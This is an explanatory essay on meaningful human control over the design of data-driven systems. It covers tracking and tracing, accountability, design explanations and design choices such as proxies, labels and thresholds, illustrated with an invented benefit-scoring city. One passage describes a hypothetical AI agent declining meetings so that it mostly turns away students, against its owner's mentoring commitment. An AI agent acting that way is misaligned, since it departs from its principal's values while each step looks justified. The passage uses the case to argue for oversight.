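# Meaningful Human Control over the Design of Data-Driven Technologies, and Explaining Designs Before Deployment and After Incidents

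## What does it mean to control a design, and to explain one?

Meaningful human control over the design of data-driven technologies is the idea that people should stay in charge of the choices made in building software that learns from data, and should remain morally responsible for what it does. Someone in charge of a design should also be able to explain it before anyone uses it and after it has done harm, though both are difficult.

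A data-driven system is software whose behaviour comes at least partly from data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, gets its criteria from messages that users have marked as junk. An automated decision system makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people. The term covers the software and the organisation and staff around it. The same program can cause harm in one office but not in another, depending on who reads its output and what they do next.

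Building such a system usually takes six stages. The builders first define the problem by choosing what the system should predict or decide. They then gather data, mostly records of past cases. In training, a computer procedure adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs fit those cases. In testing, the builders try the model on cases they held back. In deployment, the organisation uses the system on real people, and in monitoring it tracks the results so that it can retrain, alter or withdraw the system. In practice the order is looser, since builders go back to the data after a bad test. At every stage somebody makes design choices, which are decisions that affect what the system does and could have been made differently, such as what to predict or where to set a threshold.

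In an invented example, a city pays a benefit to residents on low incomes and receives more applications than its investigators can check. It commissions a model, trained on past applications and investigators' findings, to score each new application. The highest-scoring applications go to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, visit the applicant's home and hold back payment until they finish. The others go through the ordinary process. Before a high-scoring application reaches the investigators, an official in the benefits office looks it over and may overrule the score.

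### Control over use and control over design

Suppose the official opens one of these files, sees that the applicant's odd pattern of income comes from seasonal farm work, and takes the file off the investigators' pile. The official is exercising control over use. Someone exercised control over design much earlier, by deciding that the score would measure the chance of finding any error in an application rather than the chance of deliberate fraud. Because of that decision, an applicant who misread a question can score as high as one who lied. The official can overrule individual scores, but doing so doesn't change what the score measures.

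Design also affects how much control people have over a system's use. If the official's screen shows only a red number, overruling it takes some courage. If the screen lists the entries that raised the score, the official may need only a few minutes' reading to overrule it. The red number invites the official to accept the score but doesn't force them to. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, describes technology as inviting people to act in one way rather than another, and asks whether a designer should answer for what a user does when the design invited the action but did not force it.

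Control over a design does not always belong to one party, either. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, sketch a hiring system that scores job candidates' recorded video interviews. The model learned from interviews with the employer's current staff and from their annual performance reviews. The employer sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the candidate gets any explanation of how the software computes the scores. The employer therefore makes an important design choice without knowing exactly what the scores measure.

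The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is part of the system but has no meaningful control over it. An official who starts an investigation whenever a high score appears is in much the same position.

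Article 36 had already considered the people who design a weapon as well as those who use it. It discussed sensor-fused weapons, for which a commander picks a search area shortly before launch. The weapon then strikes the first object there that matches programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, though a tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander has control over the weapon's use, within limits, while whoever programmed the parameters had control over its design. Article 36 asked governments whether programming can count as human control, and UNIDIR found opinion divided. Some think control requires an operator who makes every critical decision, while others think a reliable and predictable design can be enough. Article 36 (2016) later argued that accountability should extend beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology.

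Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because it let them avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, 2024). The phrase then spread to civilian systems. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list work on automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that its growing number of uses seem to diverge and tries to align them. The weapons debate remains open. In November 2026 the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty and gave an expert group two more years of drafting (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous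 weapons*, 2026). Days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had used the phrase in its appeal to those states (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

For civilian systems, meaningful human control is best understood as control that keeps people morally responsible for what a system does. The main philosophical account sets two conditions: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts (tracking), and it must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

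### Responsibility and accountability

The worry about responsibility predates the phrase "meaningful human control". *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this principle makes it clear who is responsible. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

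Matthias argued that machines that keep learning in service break this arrangement. One example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, missing an important meeting. By then the system has changed its own parameters, so nobody, including the manufacturer, could have predicted the failure. A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which was unrealistic, or face the gap.

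The argument is strongest for the lift, which keeps changing after it leaves the factory. It is weaker for a model that stays fixed once training ends, as the city's might. Another of Matthias's examples suggests this weakness. A system for diagnosing lung cancer, meant for places with no experienced pathologist, rarely misses a cancer because its builders accepted more false alarms in exchange. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best that anyone could and deserves no blame for a false alarm. That may be right, but somebody foresaw the false alarms and chose them over missed cancers. With no expert there to check each diagnosis, that choice was also most of the human control that the system ever had. Even someone who thinks the choice was right can expect the person who made it to defend it.

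At its core, accountability means having to defend a choice to someone entitled to ask about it. The standard definition comes from Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of some sanction essential, since without it the actor is only passing on information. But Bovens prefers the word "consequences", because many ombudsmen get people redress despite having no formal power to punish.

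The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some things that organisations often call accountability. Describing the scoring model on the city's website is transparency, which helps, but no particular body has to read the page or ask about it. Consulting benefit claimants before launch is participation, which feeds into a decision but does not judge one. Accountability begins when, for example, the head of the benefits office has to appear before the council's audit committee, answer its questions about why the score counts innocent errors, and risk losing the programme if the answers are poor. A forum can call people to account even when no one is to blame, and so even where Matthias would see a responsibility gap, but those people must have an explanation to give.

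### What an explanation explains, and when

People often confuse the question of when an explanation is given with the question of what it explains. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi separated the two in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explanations given before an automated decision from those given after it, and the general workings of a system, which they called "system functionality", from the reasons for a specific decision.

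Wachter and colleagues use credit scoring as an example. Before any decision, the company can tell people what kinds of data it considers, that the output is a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set interest rates. Afterwards, it can also tell an applicant what score she got, which of her data counted and how heavily. The reasons for a decision cannot be known before it is made, so an explanation in advance can cover only how the system works in general. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for simple models that the company discloses in full, because people can then predict their own result. They drew these distinctions to argue that the EU's data protection law contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. EU law has since created such a right for certain high-risk systems, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out.

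"System functionality" is a broad heading, though. Wachter and colleagues' examples include decision trees, which are a type of model, and the requirements specification, a document in which the builders state what they want the system to do. Someone can know either one thoroughly and be ignorant of the other. An engineer with full access to the city's trained model could work out that frequent changes of income raise the score, but could not learn from the model why the city chose to predict errors of every kind, or whether a colleague had argued for predicting fraud instead and lost. It therefore makes sense to separate the trained model from the design, so that an explanation can be about one decision, the model, or the design. A design explanation is an account of what a system was built to do, how it was built to do it, and why it was built that way and not another.

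The dividing line in time also needs to move. For a single decision, what matters is whether the decision has happened yet. For a design it matters more whether the system is already in service, because until then the builders can change it without anyone having suffered from it. An ex-ante explanation is accordingly one that somebody gives before deployment, and a post-facto explanation is one that somebody gives after a decision or an incident. For the city, the combinations look like this:

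| What the explanation is about | Ex ante: before deployment | Post facto: after a decision or an incident |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | No decision exists yet. If the city used a simple points formula and published it, applicants could work out their own scores in advance. | This application scored high mainly because the applicant's stated income changed several times in a year. |
| The trained model | Which entries on the form tend to raise or lower a score, and how often the model goes wrong on test applications. | How the version in service at the time scored applications in general, and whether it did worse than in testing. |
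| The design | Why the city wants to predict errors and not fraud, why it trained the model on these past cases, and why only the highest scores go to investigators. | Why the city made those choices at the time, what alternatives it turned down, and which choice contributed to the harm. |

A true explanation of a decision may not answer a question about the design behind it. Suppose an applicant asks why the city is holding back her payment and learns that her income changed several times in a year. That is what she needs to know if she suspects a typing error in her file. But it doesn't address the objection that a city should not treat irregular work as a warning sign, because that objection is about the design.

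An engineer can examine a trained model years later if the city keeps a copy, though even this may depend on early decisions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that builders cannot add explainability afterwards and have to plan for it from the design stage. The reasons for a design choice are easier to lose. They survive in the memories of the people who made it and in design records, meaning any documents or logs from development that state a choice, its reasons or its test results. If nobody wrote down why the city preferred errors to fraud, inspecting the model later will not recover the reason.

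The term "post-hoc" can also mislead. Engineers use it for methods that explain an output of an already trained model, for example by identifying the inputs that mattered most. "Post" here means after training, not after deployment or harm, so the city's engineers could run such a method on test applications a month before launch.

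## When is a system under meaningful human control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed the tracking and tracing conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They observed that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what meaningful human control meant, and so couldn't derive laws or design guidelines from it. Most of their examples are weapons, but they say the account applies equally to automated decisions that rely on machine learning.

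Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a theory of control in the philosophy of free will, where people disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, such as upbringing or brain chemistry. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. On that view, it is hard to see how anyone could stay responsible for a decision after handing it to a machine. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided the actions came about in the right way. This allows a machine to be part of the process, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a compatibilist theory.

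### Guidance control

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the process that led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call a mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act or hold back and lead the person to do so. For example, a person with agoraphobia might see someone in the street who needs rescuing. The person with agoraphobia knows that they ought to go out and that the risk is small, but the phobia keeps them indoors. Most people would excuse them, because their mechanism barely responds to a reason they accept.

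A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method, so they are still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons rather well, but the mechanism belongs to whoever did the brainwashing.

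Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. In the previous section's invented city, the mechanism that decides whose payment stops would include the council's policy, the scoring model, the official's screen and the official. Guidance control then depends on whether this whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anybody owns it.

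### Tracking

To define responsiveness for such a mixture of people and software, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person S knows a claim P only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Suppose a viewer sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final on television, switches it off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Federer does win this year, but the viewer was watching the end of last year's final, which he also won. The BBC was showing it because rain had stopped play while the viewer was fetching coffee. The belief is true and the viewer had good grounds for it, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Condition 3 therefore fails, and the viewer doesn't know who won.

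Conditions 3 and 4 concern what would happen in different circumstances, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the same kind of reliability from machines. A weapon system that checks a target for children should report them if and only if they are there, since a single correct report could be luck. Unlike Nozick, they also require the system to respond to people's moral reasons as well as the facts. If the figures near the target are young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. The resulting tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software or equipment lie between a person and the final effect.

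A system can perform well and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their example from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which a model learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies and then sorts new photographs correctly. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the model learned to detect snow. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf, and presumably a wolf on grass as a husky. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the fault, because wolves and snow go together in those too. Somebody has to find or make photographs of huskies in snow or wolves without it.

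The city's engineers could run the same sort of test. Frequent changes of income raise an applicant's score, so they could give the model error-free applications from seasonal workers. If the scores stay high, the model is tracking irregular income and not errors. A model could pass this test and still fail to track the council's reasons. For example, the council might decide that honest mistakes do not justify withholding a payment. A score that predicts all errors would still be accurate, but it would not reflect that decision until someone retrained or replaced the model.

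No trained model is right every time, and the condition doesn't require it to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities. They say people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they don't say how.

### Tracing

The tracing condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

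With complex machinery the trail can lead through many people. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, the pilot may not be responsible for the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that a system's actions be traceable to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who meets both of these conditions:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
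- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately react to them morally, for example with blame, because of those effects and because of the role they hold.

The same person must satisfy both conditions. A weapon's programmers might know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders might accept that those decisions are theirs, but have too little training and overrate the weapon. Nobody then has both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. The same thing could easily happen in the city. The engineers might know that the score counts innocent errors but suppose that the benefits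 office allows for this, while the head of the office takes full responsibility for the score but believes it measures fraud.

The example also shows that the condition is loosely worded. The programmers are surely "in a position to understand" that people may blame them, even if they have never thought about it, so on a literal reading they meet the condition and there is no responsibility gap. There is a gap only if the condition requires somebody to actually accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write in line with this stricter reading when they say that commanders must perceive the weapon's actions as their own. But this reading has the awkward result that an engineer could help create a responsibility gap just by declining to think about the matter. Kuilman has since proposed a revised version of tracing.

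Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended tracing to ensure that somebody in the chain is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards. They doubted that official procedures could produce such a person just by assigning responsibility. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can obey the law of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A rule that makes the general responsible for these questions does not provide the knowledge needed to answer them.

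### What follows for designers

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons, but not any particular person's. They may be the reasons of a designer or a legislator, so the system need not always do what its operator wants. A self-driving car, for example, should obey society's traffic laws even if its passenger disagrees with them. Similarly, the city's scoring system could be under meaningful human control without doing what the official using it wants, if it responds to lawmakers' reasons for creating the benefit.

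Users also have a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots, for example, normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency but may override it in certain cases, so they need to know beforehand that the override works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. A supplier that refused to tell the benefits office what the score measures would break this rule, even if the score were excellent.

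The account also belongs to value-sensitive design, which tries to build moral values into technology from the start, and it applies this approach to the machine's surroundings as well as to the machine. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve the car, or planners can give it a separate lane away from them. Someone also has to find out what drivers can manage when the car hands back control, and design training and licensing to match. The city could likewise add a box for seasonal work to its application form and give officials enough time to read the files.

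Meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but it isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and because the attack can be traced back to the commander.

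### Four properties, applied to the benefit score

A designer who wants to satisfy tracking and tracing still has to work out what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers including van den Hoven, brainstormed solutions and grouped them into four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stay inside it. Car makers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the circumstances in which a system ought to work. The city's model may be able to score any application on the standard form. The city might still decide to use the score only to select applications for checking, never to refuse one, and not to use it for emergency claims, where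 a delay could leave a family without food. The software can enforce some of these limits, for example by returning no score for an emergency claim. Other limits will stay blurred because people disagree about them, so staff must be able to decide when to depart from the domain, or that the city shouldn't use a model at all.

People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In the city, the most likely mismatch is over the word "risk". The model estimates the chance that an application contains any error, but an official may read that number as the chance that the applicant is lying. The software also needs a realistic representation of the official, because someone with two minutes per file can't do the checking that the designers assumed.

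The relevant people need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow the rule that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The city's official has the authority to overrule a score. But if the screen shows only a red number, the official lacks the ability to judge when to do so, and holding them responsible for a bad investigation would make them a scapegoat. The city should then either give the official better information or place the responsibility with someone else.

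Finally, there should be explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Whoever chose to predict errors rather than fraud should have known at the time that they would answer for the results. Someone should also be able to trace a family's missing payment back to that choice and the person who made it. The city therefore has to log the decisions that shaped the design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the need for explicit links so that others can check them. They admit that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, under which a suitable person only has to exist.

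They believe that a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. A system with all four may still fall short, because each property is a matter of degree, and they give no general answer to how much of each is enough.

### Whose reasons count?

Veluwenkamp (2022), who co-authored the four properties, found that the word "reasons" in the tracking condition is ambiguous. It can mean motivating reasons, which are whatever someone acts on, or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Engineers and philosophers who tried to apply the condition had mostly written about intentions and plans, so they had taken "reasons" to mean motivating reasons.

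Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, with an argument that goes back to Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will provide it, but lacks control because they can't act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. Such facts are normative reasons, and tracking must concern them if it is supposed to be the same kind of control. If the city's designers wrongly believe that most errors are fraud, a system that follows their intentions will reproduce their mistake.

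However, the argument is hard to reconcile with the example of the unlawful attack. The commander's wish for an advantage explains the attack but arguably doesn't count in favour of it. If only normative reasons matter, it is doubtful that the weapon tracks any relevant reasons, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may have to give up either the example or this reading of their condition.

Veluwenkamp's other argument is about identifying who is responsible. Defenders of the account have said that the people whose reasons a system tracks are in control of it. But some normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everyone. If a family will go hungry without its payment, the official, the engineer and the minister all have a reason to pay quickly. Utilitarians, who think everyone should bring about as much happiness as possible, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.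 If they are right, the engineer has no reasons that the official lacks, so knowing which reasons a system tracks can't reveal who controls it.

Veluwenkamp offers defenders three responses. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting some widely held moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they lose the support of the philosophy of responsibility. Or they can stop using tracking to identify the responsible person and use tracing instead, which is the option Veluwenkamp finds most plausible.

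Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person's role makes certain reasons theirs. Their example is the head of a research group who hands her correspondence to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps. Perhaps everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, but her institution's confidentiality rule binds her as a member, and her duty to mentor students binds her as their supervisor. The agent tracks these reasons as hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their account to cases where someone holds such a role.

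The reply works well for one person with one assistant. It works less well for the city, where several jobs carry the duty to pay eligible people promptly, so tracking would still identify a group. Assigning responsibility by tracing instead seems safer there, though it depends heavily on the vague phrase "in a position to understand".

### Control for what purpose?

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, objects that people call for human control without saying what they want it for. Davidovic distinguishes five purposes, and each calls for a different arrangement and often a different explanation:

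- **Safety and precision.** People should step in wherever tests show that this reduces mistakes. A user may only need to know when not to trust the system.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** There is more freedom about where to put the responsible person, as long as the assignment is clear. That person needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the system.
- **Morality and dignity.** If it is degrading for a machine to decide that someone dies, a human has to take the final step, even if this makes nothing safer.
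- **Democratic engagement and consent.** The people affected need to understand the process well enough to agree to it or challenge it.
- **Institutional stability.** Sometimes the appearance of control is enough to maintain trust. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason.

These purposes can conflict in the city's case. If officials overrule correct scores more often than wrong ones, safety is a reason to remove them from the process, but an applicant may still feel entitled to have a person look at her file.

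Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer part of this. They did state their purposes, to avoid unreasonable risks and keep people responsible. Their account also doesn't require an official to review each case. A designer can satisfy the tracing condition, so the city could remove a harmful review and still have someone responsible. But their account deals less well with consent, because a system could track the council's reasons and trace back to a conscientious engineer while the applicants had no say. Calvert partly repairs this by asking for broad stakeholder involvement and a way to contest how well the system tracks human reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat meaningful human control as one design objective among several, which seems the better answer to Davidovic's point.

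### Attempts to measure control

According to *Human-controllable AI*, meaningful human control is still mainly an academic idea with no universally accepted definition. Most attempts to measure it come from research on automated driving. Calvert's nine principles for applying the concept include a backup in case control fails, which the original theory lacked. Designers list everyone who can influence a system, from its user to its regulator, and ask how each exerts control and whether they have the knowledge to do it. Calvert and colleagues had earlier turned this kind of assessment into a numerical score for tracing in automated vehicles. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone must first define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system.

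Interviews can show where human control breaks down without producing a score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing criteria to the experiences of 103 Tesla users. They found that the car did not always do what drivers expected, and that drivers did not always follow the required procedures.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. In the study, 24 people drove a simulator with partly automated steering. In each of eight automated trials, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In half the trials, driver and automation steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other half, control passed to the driver when they pushed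 the wheel hard enough. After each trial, the drivers rated statements based on three of the four properties, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

As George and colleagues had predicted, drivers who steered harder against the automation were less likely to feel that the vehicle understood their intentions. But drivers who reacted slowly felt more in control, when the researchers had expected them to feel less. This is a reason not to rely on questionnaires, since a person can feel in control while responding late to a danger. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers.

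Measuring part (a) of the tracing condition requires a standard of understanding. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both conditions to scientific research that relies on machine learning and takes the standard from each discipline. A benefits office has no equally settled standard for how well its head should understand a model.

Baum and colleagues suggest a way to make tracking testable for AI agents. The person in charge writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a decision back. If the agent tracks this document, changing the document should change the agent's behaviour. The person also has to inspect long stretches of the agent's work. An agent might have a good reason for each meeting it declines in a week, yet turn away mostly students, against its owner's commitment to mentoring.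 In 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had drawn the underlying distinction between reasons close to a single action and the more distant plans and values behind it. Officials in the city who check scores one at a time could miss the same kind of pattern, for instance that most of the payments on hold belong to seasonal workers.

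## Which design choices decide how a system treats people?

Suppose most of the payments the city has put on hold turn out to be for seasonal workers. The cause could lie in any of eight design choices: the problem the city set out to solve, the quantity it chose to predict, the labels, the data, the inputs, the model and its training objective, the threshold, or the officials' screen. Each has alternatives, and choosing among them involves judging whose interests matter and how much, even when the choice looks purely technical.

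### The problem to solve

A city that loses money to faulty benefit applications can train a model to choose which ones to investigate. It could also rewrite the question that most applicants get wrong, or use the same records to find residents who qualify for the benefit but have never claimed it. Investigating applicants treats them as responsible for errors that the form may have caused.

A model can make accurate predictions and still serve a goal that many people would reject. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe US universities that predict how big a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who then pay the rest of their tuition and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The university could instead have used a model to help find the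 most diverse group of students likely to reach a certain graduation rate.

Designers also decide whom the system scores, a group that *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls the "prediction universe". If the city scores only new applications, the system won't flag people who have claimed for years, whatever their files contain.

### The quantity to predict

Goals such as "hire good people" or "help the sickest patients" involve qualities nobody has measured directly, so designers predict a measurable stand-in, or proxy. An employer who wants personable sales staff may predict sales figures instead, because they are easier to monitor.

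*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of a proxy's effects, examined commercial software that US health systems use to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient will cost the following year. In the health system studied, patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient scored below that but above the 55th percentile, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

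Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include barriers to care and distrust of the health system. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

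The study contains two estimates of how much this mattered, which measure different things. One comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was predicting, which would not be available to any model in advance.

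The other estimate comes from an experiment with real models and is a better guide to the effect of this design choice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. All three models did reasonably well at predicting one another's outcomes, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed much difference.

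Predicting cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and the rest of the industry predicted costs too. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. This reduced the bias by 84% on one measure, with no other change to the model. Seven years later, the case still appears in arguments about who is responsible for clinical AI, including Agyei's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026).

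### The labels

The model learns from past cases, each with a recorded answer called a label. Predicting crime, for example, requires a record of who committed crimes, but police departments only have records of arrests. Passi and Barocas point out that arrests are a racially biased record of crime, so a model that learns from them will repeat the bias. Testing won't expose the problem if the test cases have the same faulty labels.

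The city's labels come from its investigators' findings. If investigators used to look harder at seasonal workers, they will have found more of their mistakes, and the model will learn to predict more mistakes from seasonal workers. The city also has to decide how to handle applications that nobody investigated. It can label them error-free, leave them out, or pay investigators to check a random sample. Labelling them error-free costs nothing, but it builds the investigators' old suspicions into the model. A random sample would give a fairer picture, but the city would have to investigate some people whom nobody suspects.

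### The data and the inputs

Designers then choose which past cases to use. They often drop small groups because there are too few cases to learn from, to protect privacy, or for convenience. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, cite a review of 280 experiments in which even fairness researchers filtered out members of ethnic minorities. The model still scores people from those groups once it is in use, so designers who drop them from the data accept that it may work less well for them.

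The inputs are the facts about each person that the model may use. Removing sensitive facts, the usual precaution, did not prevent bias in the health software, which excluded race. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a parole system that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. Similarly, the city could delete nationality and occupation from its data and still single out seasonal workers by their changing incomes.

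How designers prepare an input can matter as much as whether they include it. If the city gave the model each applicant's yearly income instead of monthly figures, the data would no longer show the ups and downs of seasonal work, but the model might also miss some errors. The city therefore has to decide whether an irregular income is an acceptable reason to suspect someone, even if it helps to predict errors.

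### The model and its training objective

A model can be a short points formula that an applicant could work out on paper, or a combination of hundreds of decision trees that nobody can follow by eye. If the complicated model is more accurate, the city must decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a formula people can check.

Training also needs an objective, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the past cases. The simplest objective counts every mistake equally. Suppose 500 of the city's 10,000 applications contain errors. A model that clears everybody makes 500 mistakes, so it is 95% accurate but finds none of the errors. The designers can make a missed error count for more than a false alarm, but then they have to decide how much more. They could also weight each error by the money involved, which would make the model more likely to flag people with large claims.

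If the designers want the objective to include fairness, they have to choose a definition. Under equalised odds, the model flags the same share of faulty applications in every group, and the same share of error-free ones. Under calibration, a given score means the same chance of an error in every group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that the two definitions cannot both hold except in special cases, such as when predictions are perfect or every group has the same rate of errors. This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, of racial discrimination because the score violated equalised odds, and Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. If seasonal workers do make more mistakes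 on the form, the city will also have to choose between these definitions.

### The threshold

The model gives each application a score, and the threshold is the score above which the city investigates. Leave aside the official who can overrule a score, and suppose that testing produced these results for the 10,000 applications:

| Applications flagged | Errors found | Errors missed | People wrongly investigated | Accuracy |
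|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 700 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 1,600 | 83% |

Lowering the threshold to flag 2,000 applications instead of 1,000 finds 100 more errors and puts 900 more people through an investigation they did not deserve. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing the threshold, because it is highest when the city investigates nobody.

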